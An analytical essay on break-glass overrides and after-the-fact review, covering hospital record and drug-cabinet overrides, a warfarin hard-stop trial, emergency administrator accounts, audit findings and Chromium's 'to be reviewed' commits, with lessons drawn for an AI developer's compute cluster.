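If access rules keep stopping people who have good reasons to open records, a hospital could drop most of those rules and rely on checking afterwards. Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle make this case for electronic health records in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*. A physician who cannot open a record, even for a reason as trivial as a forgotten pass, may misdiagnose the patient or repeat a test. They also argue that no access rule can cover every circumstance, so medical staff should at least be able to authorise their own exceptions and justify them later.

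The system checks who the user is and a few basic permissions, then opens the record. Suppose Dr David reads the record of his patient Alice. His software has already logged that the hospital lets doctors read their own patients' records, and that Alice became his patient. Later, the hospital's privacy officer finds the access in the database log and asks David to justify it. His software searches his log for a formal proof that he was allowed to read the record, and a second, much simpler program checks the proof. In the paper's notation, an extract *E* from David's log has to prove a formula *P*, here *mayRead(David, record)*.

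An auditor can trace a chain of permissions. For example, Alice may have allowed David to share her medical data with other doctors. If one of them reads the data and cites David's permission, the auditor accepts that proof and then asks David to show that he had the right to give permission.

At Haga, the person checking a file had to reconstruct the treatment team from scratch. The system that Dekker and colleagues propose would have made this easier, because the user has to produce the evidence and the auditor only has to verify it. Unlike a check at the moment of access, an audit can also enforce duties that fall due later, such as notifying another doctor within two days.

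They expressly leave open how auditors should choose which actions to examine, which is where Haga failed. Auditors could demand a proof for every access, since a program does the checking, but the hospital could then just as well require the proof before it opens the record. The two approaches would differ only when no proof exists, because somebody forgot to log an event or the patient has just arrived. Requiring proof beforehand would then keep the doctor out, whereas an audit would allow the access and review it later. Auditing is clearly better for an emergency department, but less obviously better when a secretary wants to read a psychiatric file and nothing is urgent.

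### Disclosure cannot be undone

The main objection to relying on audit is that it comes too late. The hospital can discipline the 85 employees who read the well-known patient's file, but it cannot make them forget what they read. A patient may get compensation. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) discusses a Dutch ruling that held Bravis, a hospital in Roosendaal, liable for damage from an employee's unlawful look at a patient's file. But compensation does not make the information private again, and recovering a stolen copy of an AI model is no easier.

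Supporters of audit can answer that it works mainly by deterring improper openings, which requires employees to expect that someone will check. At Haga, 85 employees looked even though they knew, or could have known, that the system logged them. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the hospital examined only seven files in ten months, so employees had little reason to fear being caught. Deterrence also depends on people having something to lose, so it does little against an employee who is about to leave and nothing against an outsider using a stolen account. A second login factor, which Haga lacked, would have helped against such an outsider.

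A hospital can let staff open ordinary records freely and audit that access afterwards, while requiring prior permission for records whose disclosure would do the most harm. Haga partly did this by handling psychiatry and sexology records separately, but staff could open those with the emergency button too.

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes a way to limit how much of a patient's record an emergency override reveals. The emergency request must include biometric proof of the patient's identity and live measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, not just a doctor's typed reason. The system infers the patient's condition from these measurements and opens only the relevant parts of the record. In simulations with synthetic data, it withheld most irrelevant items and showed the clinically essential ones.

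An employee who was just curious about a celebrity would hardly be able to supply the celebrity's current blood pressure. But the system is designed for patients who are physically present and connected to sensors, and most of the Norwegian exceptions concerned letters, phone calls and test results. If the system misjudges the patient's condition, it may also withhold an old note the doctor needs. Muslim and Grégoire have so far tested it only in simulation.

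## Restricting medication overrides: what trials and audits found

Hospitals also let staff override the checks on drugs, and here researchers have tested what happens when a hospital makes the check stricter.

An automated dispensing cabinet is a computerised cabinet that stores drugs on a hospital ward. Normally a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist checks the order, and the drug appears under the patient's name on the cabinet's screen. A break-glass override lets a nurse take the drug out before the pharmacist has checked the order.

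The other kind of override happens when a doctor enters an order and the prescribing software warns of a problem, such as a high dose or an allergy. The doctor can change the order or proceed with it. Dismissing an alert is a less serious step than overriding a cabinet, because the doctor declares no emergency and the alert is only advice, which may be wrong for that patient. The two override rates are therefore not comparable.

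### How often staff override

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Korea over 18 months. Its 611 physicians entered 748,339 medication orders, which set off 102,887 alerts. They overrode 65,616 of the alerts, or 63.8 percent, which is about 9 overridden alerts per 100 orders. Earlier studies that Yoo and colleagues cite, mostly from American hospitals, found override rates of 73 to 93 percent.

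The Korean alerts appeared as a line of text on the order screen and did not interrupt the doctor. The researchers had to infer an override from the order itself, for example when the dose stayed the same after a dose alert. They could not tell whether the doctor had read the alert.

Urgency does not explain the 64 percent override rate, because doctors overrode less often for the sickest patients. The rate was 57.1 percent for patients in the most severe category and 68.6 percent for those in the least severe, and the pattern held after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for other factors. For patients with cuts, the rate was 86.4 percent. The hospital did not record the reasons for the overrides or their outcomes, so many of them may have been correct. For example, a doctor stitching a cut may know that the dose is fine.

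Figures for cabinets are scarcer. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 papers on dispensing cabinets but gives no overall override rate. Its most useful figure comes from a 2022 study by Paterson and colleagues in an American emergency department. For about 27 percent of the drugs that staff took out by override, the pharmacist had approved the order by the time the patient received the drug, so the override saved no time. In the other 73 percent, the override got the drug to the patient sooner, but that does not prove the patient needed it sooner.

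### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used an override to take the wrong drug from a medication cabinet. The patient, Charlene Murphey, was 75 and recovering from a brain bleed. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her before a scan, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order reached the cabinet at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49.

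The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was training a new colleague. She searched for Versed under Murphey's name and did not find it because the cabinet listed it under its generic name (University of Florida, 2022). She switched to override, which gave her access to many more drugs, typed "VE" and picked the first result. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. The cabinet logged the withdrawal at 2:59. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29, and Murphey died early the next morning.

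Vaught made several errors of her own. She bypassed an on-screen message that reserved overrides for urgent orders. She did not check the name on the vial, which had a paralysis warning on its cap. The drug was a powder that she had to dissolve, whereas Versed needs no mixing. After the injection, she left without monitoring the patient. She admitted the mix-up, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect.

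The evidence about the condition of the hospital's systems is mostly testimony. Vaught told the state nursing board that overriding was "something we did as part of our practice every day". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*, she said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but other witnesses supported her. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse and prosecution witness, testified that all the hospital's nurses faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them. The research firm Advisory Board (2022) reports that Leanna Craft, a nurse educator in the neurological intensive care unit, also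 said nurses commonly used overrides because of delays.

The hospital had introduced a new electronic record system in November 2017. Vaught's lawyer argued that the record system, the cabinets and the pharmacy were not exchanging information in time. The hospital's medication safety officer disputed part of this and testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. As of the trial, Vanderbilt had neither confirmed nor denied that its nurses widely used overrides. The testimony makes it very likely that overriding was routine there in late 2017 and that delays were the main reason, but the override rate cannot be determined from it.

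The pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes before this override, so delay does not explain it. Vaught only needed to search for "midazolam" to find the drug. Earlier delays may still have contributed indirectly. A nurse who has seen many drugs appear late will probably assume that a missing drug is also delayed and override without thinking about it, which is an example of normalization of deviance.

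Vecuronium was on the hospital's override list because doctors sometimes need to paralyse a patient at once to insert a breathing tube. After the death, the hospital removed vecuronium from the list but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, judging that a delay in an emergency would be more dangerous than a possible mix-up. That decision was defensible, but nurses could still make much the same mistake with rocuronium. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* warned that this type of error could happen anywhere, given weaknesses common in hospitals.

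Vanderbilt analysed the error internally but did not report it to state or federal regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip. Federal inspectors arrived unannounced on 31 October 2018, ten months after the death. *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), from CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, records their finding that the hospital had put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The measures the hospital promised in reply included compulsory training and three months of weekly checks on the charts of five random patients per unit. According to KFF Health News, a state investigator testified that health officials thought Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the officials disciplined only the nurse.

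### Shorter lists, required reasons and faster orders

Hospitals have tried several ways to reduce overrides, but very few have published override rates from before and after the change. Jung and colleagues describe several remedies for medication cabinets but report no before-and-after rates for any of them.

Shortening the override list should reduce overrides almost by definition, since nurses cannot override the cabinet for a drug that is not on the list. One paper in the review recommends removing high-risk drugs such as methotrexate and fentanyl from emergency-department cabinets, so that staff have to request them from the pharmacy and a pharmacist screens each order. But a careful review of the list can also lengthen it, as happened at one American hospital, where pharmacists increased the number of drugs approved for override from 80 to 106. They also cut the number of cabinet settings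 that staff had to maintain from 5,600 to 541, so the changes may well have been an improvement, but one that would not show up as a drop in overrides.

The best evidence on requiring a reason for an override comes from prescribing alerts, and it is discouraging. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can cause bleeding. Some clinicians got a standard alert they could ignore, and others got one they had to answer. Having to answer made no detectable difference (adjusted odds ratio 1.22, where 1 means no effect; 95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The result is consistent with the Norwegian record systems, which accepted a single character as a justification.

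Requiring a reason for an override might be more effective if the reason determined which drugs the user could access. In 2019, Rhodes and colleagues proposed that nurses first select the medical purpose of an override and then get access based on that purpose. A nurse looking for a drug to calm a patient would then not need to be shown a paralysing drug. Jung and colleagues describe this only as a proposal and report no results.

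Faster pharmacist approval would prevent only some overrides. In Paterson's emergency department, the pharmacist had already approved the orders for 27 percent of overridden drugs in time. Those nurses needed to know that the approval had come through, or to trust that it would. Faster approval could have reduced only the other 73 percent, and only where a doctor had entered an order. Other papers in the review attribute overrides to queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits, which faster approval would not fix.

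Doctors can override most alerts and still change enough orders to make the alerts worthwhile. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing.

### The trial of a nearly hard stop

A hard stop is a block that the user cannot override alone. Brian Strom's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to one in a separate randomised trial, published in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the design and results in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*.

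The trial tested a computer block on ordering warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. At two of the university's hospitals, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, to the block or to a control group. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, as was already the practice. In the other group, the computer refused the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

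Clinicians could get round the block either by calling the pharmacist or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control arm, the computer recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it.

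| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

The block cut the share of alerts that ended in a reorder by about half, from 86.5 to 43 percent, a much larger drop than the alert requiring an answer produced. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians in the intervention arm were 88 percent less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure matches a fall in the odds rather than the probability. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

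The university's ethics board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that leaving the control group without it seemed wrong. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers look for harm every month. They found four cases in the intervention arm:

- a three-day delay in starting the antibiotic
- a critically ill patient who did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment
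- a one-day delay in warfarin
- a three-day delay in warfarin

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board nevertheless stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. According to PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US health agency, the hospitals abandoned the block and went back to the pharmacist's call. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

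If all four cases were among the 52 patients the block affected, about one in thirteen had treatment delayed or missed. The researchers looked for harm that the block had likely or definitely caused, so there is no comparable count for the control arm. They also did not establish how much bleeding the block prevented, so the ethics board had to weigh the delays without that figure. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

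The patients harmed were those who needed the drug promptly, the people an override is meant to help. The wording of the alert may have contributed. It included an exception for urgent need of the antibiotic but not of warfarin, and two of the four cases were delays in warfarin. Clinicians could still have called the pharmacist about warfarin, but the message did not mention this option. They could also get past the alert quickly by typing the right reason in its window, but they did so for only seven alerts and did not abuse this route. One narrow reason that a colleague can check against the patient's diagnosis is perhaps harder to misuse than a general claim of urgency.

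### What carries over to computing

The trial covered one pair of drugs in one health system for six months. It supports the general expectation that blocking a request will change behaviour more than warning about it, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of how engineers would respond. The Korean rate of 64 percent is not a forecast for a cluster either, because a prescribing alert is a guess about a patient and the doctor's judgement is often better. An admission check that finds no valid signature is rarely wrong about the signature, even if the job is harmless.

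Delay is also usually less harmful on an AI developer's research cluster than in a hospital. A research job that waits an hour for a reviewer usually wastes money and tries people's patience, so the developer can restrict overrides more strictly than a hospital can for drugs. Outages and urgent security fixes are exceptions. For urgent cases, the Philadelphia design needed a pharmacist who could be reached by phone, and a cluster would need a reviewer available at all hours.

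Override logs do not show delays of this kind. If a clinician met the block and gave up, no override was recorded, so the case was counted the same way as one in which the block had prevented a dangerous prescription. Strom's group found the four patients only because the ethics board had required monthly checks. A company that puts a hard stop on its cluster would likewise have to ask its engineers what happened after their jobs were refused.

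## Emergency administrator accounts in companies and government

An emergency administrator account gives its user control of a whole system, such as a company's accounts or the service that logs its employees in, whereas a hospital override gives access to one patient's record or one drug at a time. Organisations keep these accounts for repairs that need more rights than anyone has in their daily work, and for times when the regular administrators cannot log in. Privileged access management is the security term for the tools and procedures that control, time-limit and record the use of administrator accounts.

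*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, covers such overrides in control AC-3(10). An organisation that adopts this control must "employ an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" and specify which conditions justify an override and which roles may use it. NIST's examples of conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical missions or business functions.

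AC-3(10) sets no maximum number of overrides and no deadline for reviewing them, and it refers to other controls for the details of logging and review. Its strictness therefore depends mostly on how the organisation fills in the blanks. An organisation that writes "whenever operations require it" in the first blank could formally comply even if people use the override every day.

### One use, from request to review

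SAP, a German company, makes software that many large organisations use for accounting, purchasing and payroll. It calls its emergency accounts firefighter IDs. SAP's *Preparing Emergency Access Management* gives the example of an accountant who urgently has to correct financial documents from earlier periods but whose normal rights do not allow it.

The accountant requests access to a firefighter account for certain dates. The account's "owner", the person responsible for it, approves the request. When the accountant starts a session, the system asks for a reason code from a list written by the administrators, then opens a window in which the accountant works under the firefighter account. Only one person can use the account at a time. The company also has to install code that blocks direct logins to the account, because a direct login would bypass the reason code.

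The system logs the session. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session*, the log can include the transactions the accountant ran, commands to the operating system, and the old and new values of any changed data. SAP's sample report shows changes to a supplier's house number and phone number. The log then goes to a "controller", who can approve it, ask the accountant for more information or forward it to someone else. Access ends when the approved period expires. According to SAP PRESS, auditors may later check whether the actions match the reasons given.

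If the user has seen a password, someone also has to change it after the session, or the user can log in again without asking anyone.

SAP's design has several gaps. The owner approves a period, and the accountant can open any number of sessions within it. If that period is a year, the approval is closer to a standing exception than to permission for one emergency. Administrators can also assign firefighter accounts without approval. SAP does not yet offer detailed logging for web browser sessions, and for other sessions it can collect only what the target system is set up to capture.

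The log also lists the accountant's actions under the firefighter account's name, so a reviewer has to match them to whoever was using it at the time. SAP offers a second version in which people keep their own accounts and receive extra rights for a limited period, so the log shows their own names.

### Microsoft's accounts in a safe

Microsoft's guidance for Entra ID, the service that many organisations use for employee logins, describes emergency accounts meant for times when no administrator can log in. This can happen when the login service depends on another company's system that has failed, or when a phone network is down and administrators cannot receive their login codes.

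Microsoft recommends that organisations have at least two emergency accounts with full administrator rights that never expire. These accounts should use a different login method from the regular administrator accounts, and the organisation should exempt them from any login rule that could block them. It should keep the credentials, preferably hardware security keys, in fireproof safes at separate locations, and let authorised staff use the accounts only from a designated secure computer.

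An administrator can sign in to an emergency account without a colleague's approval, but the system alerts other administrators each time. A review team then decides whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks the logs to see whether the person's actions fitted the purpose. The organisation also tests the accounts at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes.

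This makes unusual use easy to spot. Four drills a year on each of two accounts produce eight sign-ins, and there should be no others in a year without emergencies. If the log shows 60, somebody has probably started using the accounts for ordinary work. SAP's firefighter accounts have no such baseline because they also cover urgent repairs, which a busy finance department may need every month.

Microsoft's steps after an emergency do not include changing the credentials. The omission matters less with a hardware key than with a password, because nobody can memorise the key, but someone has to make sure it goes back into the safe. Microsoft does recommend changing the safe's combination regularly and whenever someone who knows it leaves.

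Microsoft's default advice is not to link emergency accounts to individual employees, so that several administrators can use them. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability. The login record shows the account and network address but not the person, so the organisation also needs a record of who opened the safe. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative for organisations that care more about accountability.

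### What public auditors have found

Public auditors tend to report on powerful accounts as a group, without counting emergency sessions separately. Their reports show that organisations often fail to check these accounts, but contain less evidence of how often people use emergency rights for ordinary work.

Internal auditors at the United Nations' World Food Programme examined accounts that could change tables and settings in the agency's SAP system. The agency had given some of these accounts to people who may not have needed them, without setting an end date, or had left them unlocked between uses. The auditors checked the activity logs and found that people had used the accounts only for a system upgrade.

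That is reassuring about misuse, but an upgrade is planned work rather than an emergency, and anyone who stole the credentials could still have done damage. The agency already knew that the logs weren't being reviewed, because its internal auditors had raised the problem in 2017.

In New South Wales, state auditors found in 2024 that 9 of 26 agencies did not effectively restrict their privileged accounts or did not effectively monitor them. GovTech Review's *State government agencies still struggling with securing user access* reports that the auditors made four high-risk findings, three of them about privileged access. One agency repeatedly revoked and reinstated high-level access, without the necessary approvals, for a user who did not need it. Each grant may have looked temporary, and anyone who checked the list of accounts while the access was revoked would have missed it. The agency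 could have spotted the pattern by counting how often the same person received the access.

Dickinson (2024) reports in *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review* that another agency created three undocumented privileged accounts for two IT projects. It then left such accounts dormant, including one that gave unrestricted access to a finance system that several agencies shared. At yet another agency, privileged accounts locked after repeated failed login attempts, and nobody investigated. The cause may have been a forgotten password or an attacker guessing passwords.

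A follow-up audit by the Government of Canada found that officials had removed excessive access to an SAP system but had not reviewed the audit trails during the implementation period. Removing access prevents future misuse, but somebody still has to read the logs to find out whether anyone misused it earlier.

Sometimes the logs are too poor for a review to work. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in *Most Internal Revenue Service Applications Do Not Have Sufficient Audit Trails* (July 2020) that most applications at the US tax agency could not reliably reveal unauthorised access to sensitive information. Auditors at the City of College Station in Texas found that the city could reuse a user ID after 12 weeks, so the same ID in an old log and a new one might refer to different people. The city had also let some finance staff approve their own changes to supplier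 records and ledger entries, so they could have avoided a second check without using an emergency account.

Governments also withhold details for security reasons. *IT Audit of the City of San Diego's SAP Privileged User Access* (2017), from the San Diego Office of the City Auditor, covered system logs from May to December 2016 and made three findings and five recommendations. The city's IT department agreed with all of them. The auditors put the findings in a confidential report because publishing them could help an attacker. That is reasonable, but the city could have published the number of emergency sessions and the override rate without revealing a weakness. Published data on emergency access will remain scarce as long as auditors keep these numbers confidential too.

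Problems can persist after an organization agrees with an auditor's findings. The Queensland Audit Office reported 13 significant and 198 other deficiencies in the IT controls of the state's public bodies in 2025. The total was lower than the year before, but almost half of the deficiencies from earlier years were still open. The auditors consistently found problems in areas including privileged accounts and monitoring. These figures cover all IT controls, so they don't show how many deficiencies concerned emergency accounts.

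### How review becomes a signature

An organisation can follow its review procedure and still learn nothing from it. My Daily Executive's *How to Audit IT General Controls, Basis Settings, and SAP S/4HANA Security* (2026), a blog post by a practising auditor, describes procedures that are often inadequate because the logs are so long that reviewers are unlikely to notice anything unexpected. One person's experience is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible.

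Suppose a controller has to review 20 emergency sessions a week, each with 1,500 log lines. Reading them at two seconds a line would take almost 17 hours. A controller who also has a full-time job will probably look at the reason code, scroll through a few lines and approve the session. After a year of harmless sessions, the controller has little reason to spend more time on the next one. This is normalization of deviance among the reviewers, and it can happen even if everyone uses the accounts properly.

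Controllers may also not understand the logs they are reading. One of SAP's support notes is titled *Firefighter Log Summary Report too much technical for FF Controllers*. A finance manager can probably recognise a changed supplier address but may not know whether an operating-system command was necessary.

itelligence's *The Importance of Firefighter Log Analysis for SAP GRC Firefighter Controller* says that frequent notices can be "really annoying" to a controller, and explains how to send them once a day. Each session still arrives as a separate item, because auditors need a review of each one. But a controller who opens a day's worth at once can easily approve them all without reading them closely, and the records will look the same as if each had been reviewed carefully.

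Auditors who check six months later can run a report of the approvals, according to NTT DATA Business Solutions' *What is the SAP GRC Firefighter Controller?*. The report shows that the controller approved a session, but not whether the controller read the log. The consultancy suggests that controllers answer questions such as whether there was an incident number, whether the actions matched the intended ones, and whether there was an emergency at all. Someone outside the team can check the incident number fairly easily, but judging whether the work could have waited usually requires somebody who knows the work.

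The controller who reviews a session is often the user's manager, who may have ordered the correction and wanted it done before the books closed. SAP bars users from being controllers of the same firefighter account, but it does not bar their managers. itelligence adds that companies need to install fixes from SAP to stop controllers approving their own sessions. Another SAP support note, *Firefighter owner can assign any firefighter ID to any controller*, describes a weakness that lets the person who approves access influence who reviews its use.

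A company could bring in a more independent reviewer from another department, but that person is less likely to understand the log. The conference slides *Leveraging Analytics to Uncover and Correct Firefighter Issues* (Gordy and Thomasetti, 2024) list finding informed owners who can review effectively as one of the main obstacles. A company may therefore need a colleague who understands the work to read every session and an independent auditor to check a few of them.

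Gordy and Thomasetti also warn that business departments will push back when asked to perform their own transactions. This suggests that people with emergency accounts had been doing some of the departments' ordinary work. If so, better log review would not be enough. The departments would also need staff with the permissions and time to do the work.

### The case against standing privileges

Some security specialists want to abolish emergency accounts with permanent rights. In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) argue that permanent rights are as useful to a thief as to their owner, and that people accumulate them because granting access is easier than taking it away. Bistolfi and Georgescu work at AlienGiraffe AI and Hodson advises it. They are not neutral, because their white paper promotes a system based on temporary access.

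Under one proposal, emergency accounts could only request temporary rights. Several authorised people would have to approve each request. The system would then grant the rights for a very short, preset period, alert the security team at once, record everything and revoke the rights automatically.

The strongest argument for granting administrator rights only during emergencies is that it greatly reduces the time in which stolen credentials are useful. A permanently active account has full rights for all 8,760 hours of the year. If an organisation has three emergencies a year and grants two hours of access for each, the account has those rights for six hours, or about 0.07 percent of the year. A thief would have to take control of the account during those hours, while the real user was working, or persuade the approvers to grant access at another time.

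Their examples are less convincing. They attribute a breach at Microsoft to an attacker using an account with "exactly this type of elevated access", but by their own description the attacker got in through an old test account that had gained too many rights over time, not an emergency account. They also cite a leak at Toyota, where a misconfiguration left data open to the public for about ten years. These incidents are good evidence against forgotten permissions, but they provide little evidence about an account whose key is in a safe and whose every use sets off an alarm.

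Temporary rights can also become routine. The agency in New South Wales, for example, revoked and reinstated the same user's access. Requiring several approvers makes this harder if they consider each request, but if they receive ten a day, they may approve them out of habit, as controllers can do when signing off logs. NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating the people who give two-person approval, to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells them to consider the risk of requiring a second person when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

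### When the approval system is down

The main objection to abolishing permanent rights is that the approval system can also fail. Microsoft describes how an organisation can lock itself out when every administrator needs approval to activate their rights before using them. If the organisation has not named any approvers, the job falls to administrators whose rights are already active. If there are none, nobody can approve the first request. The organisation can also be locked out if it has removed all the named approvers from its directory. Microsoft therefore recommends that emergency accounts keep their rights permanently, which is the opposite of what Bistolfi and colleagues propose.

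A much larger failure occurred on 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, explained the cause on the company's engineering blog the next day. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the network between the data centres disconnected all of them. A bug kept one of Facebook's tools from stopping the command. The company's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres and withdrew their own addresses from the internet.

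Engineers could not reach the data centres through either the normal network or the separate one intended for such cases. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but strict physical security slowed them down, and the equipment was hard to modify even in person. Janardhan nevertheless thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

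An approval system for administrator rights or an override of a signed-code check would have been unreachable if it depended on the same network, though he did not say that such an approval system was among the broken tools. A company whose emergency rights were all temporary could then have been unable to grant any of them. Permanent rights would not have been enough either, because an engineer still has to reach the machine to use them.

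The outage is therefore better evidence for keeping emergency access independent of the systems it is meant to repair than for keeping permanent rights in general. Microsoft's design separates emergency access to cloud services from emergency access to the organisation's own machines, so that one does not depend on the other. If a login device needs a network, Microsoft recommends at least two network paths that are unlikely to fail together.

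SAP has a more limited solution. If its central access system is down, firefighters can start a session directly on the target system, and someone there can extend an assignment that has expired. This does not work if the target system is unreachable, or for sessions in a web browser.

An organisation can keep the second person's approval without relying on a network, for example by using a safe that takes two people to open. This is slow at night and requires both people to be nearby. The alarm also needs a backup in case the network fails. The machine should at least store the record locally and send it once the connection returns.

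Most emergency work happens while the approval system is working. An accountant correcting last month's figures, for example, can wait for temporary rights, and Bistolfi and colleagues' design suits that case well. The organisation can then reserve one or two permanent accounts for restoring the login and approval systems, and test those accounts regularly. If someone uses a permanent account on a day when the approval system was working, the reviewer should find out why. The person may have misused the account, or the approvers may have taken so long to answer that using the safe was quicker.

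## Chromium's "to be reviewed" commits and their removal in 2021

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Until March 2021, its developers could add a change to the shared code without waiting for a review by marking it "TBR" ("to be reviewed") and naming a colleague who would read it later. The project then blocked this on its servers and built several narrower alternatives for the work that had relied on it. The developers argued about the practice and its removal on public mailing lists, so the case is unusually well documented.

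Chromium requires each change to be approved by someone other than the author and by an owner of every directory it touches. Owners are experienced developers listed in a file in that directory. If the author is an owner, any other committer (a developer with the right to add code) can do the review. A "to be reviewed" (TBR) commit could bypass either requirement. It acted earlier than an override of a cluster's admission check, because it let code into the repository rather than letting a program run.

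### How TBR worked

In early 2019, Chromium's *Code Reviews* told developers to add the reviewer's address to the review tool, end the change's description with a line beginning "TBR=", and send a message explaining who should read what. The reviewer was still supposed to read the change, and the author had to address any comments in a follow-up.

Developers were supposed to use TBR rarely. The most common use was to revert a change that had broken the build, as long as the change was no more than a few days old and the revert needed no complicated merging. Developers could also use TBR to restore a reverted change unaltered. It was also allowed for mechanical changes, such as updating calls in many directories after adding a parameter to a common function, and for documentation, except policy documents such as the review rules.

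Neither urgency alone nor a slow reviewer was a valid reason to use TBR. If a reviewer was slow, the developer was supposed to contact them or find another one. This made TBR an unusual override, since the usual argument for break-glass is that some things can't wait. TBR was closer to the general exception in Norwegian hospitals, which covered ordinary needs that the access rule handled badly.

Google had a stricter version for its own main repository. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), only an owner could commit an urgent change before review. The owner still had to name a reviewer, and the system sent both of them reminders until the reviewer approved the change. Chromium's written rules mentioned no such reminders and left the author to send the email.

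### "Trivial" changes and missing emails

In *PSA*, a March 2013 message to Chromium's developers, Abd-El-Malek (2013) complained that people were landing unreviewed changes. He accepted TBR for fixing a broken build and for reverts and merges. When an interface's owners had reviewed a change to it, he also accepted TBR for the owners of the code that the change affected. He ruled it out for very simple changes, changes somebody else had asked for, and times when the reviewer was away.

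James Hawkins replied that most of the TBRs he received as an owner were for changes that the author and other reviewers considered trivial, but he pointed out that a trivial change can cause a catastrophic bug. Lei Zhang often found his name on TBR lines without having received an email, so those changes had a reviewer on record who didn't know about them.

Another developer, Mattias Nissler, thought people had seen permitted TBRs and concluded, perhaps unconsciously, that TBR was fine for trivial changes in general. This resembles the normalization of deviance, except that the precedents were legitimate.

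Owners also granted their own standing exceptions. Peter Kasting told people to use TBR for his approval on purely mechanical changes that someone had already reviewed. A comment in one high-level owners file allowed TBR for adding, renaming or removing entries in certain build files. These exceptions were probably sensible, but a developer who moved between directories would have met a different rule in each.

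Dominic Mazzoni gave the strongest defence of the people breaking the rule. He described waiting four or five days for an owner to review a change of fewer than ten lines. Telling people to find another reviewer is not much help when only a few people can approve the change.

The thread that Abd-El-Malek started also included a proposal to penalize developers who broke the build after skipping the automatic tests. They would collect points, and the worst offenders would serve extra days as "sheriff", the person on duty to keep the build working. Mark Larson objected that being sheriff was a responsibility rather than a punishment. He wanted to make it as easy as possible for people to do the right thing.

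### One marker with several meanings

By 2018 Chromium had moved to Gerrit, a review system in which a reviewer approves a change by giving it a "Code-Review +1". According to Chromium's guide to the new system, developers who wanted to land a TBR change before anyone else had approved it had to give it the +1 themselves. In February of that year, Gable (2018) proposed in *RFC* that this self-approval should signal a TBR, so that developers would no longer have to write the TBR line. He argued that this would simplify the tools and make TBR changes easier to audit.

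The discussion showed that people understood the existing procedure poorly. The TBR line could contain any text, not just the name of a real reviewer. Colin Blundell used TBR "pretty frequently" and hadn't known that he might need to approve his own changes. Gable himself first described the procedure wrongly and corrected his account when a colleague pointed to the commit history.

Two developers also said that people regularly confused the +1 that starts a test run with the +1 that approves a change. An author could therefore approve their own change by accident. The log would then record an override that nobody decided to make, and there would be no point in asking the author to justify it.

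Gable wanted a single mechanism for every kind of bypass. Dirk Pranke was not convinced, because he thought the record had to distinguish between different reasons for a bypass. The next dispute supports Pranke's view.

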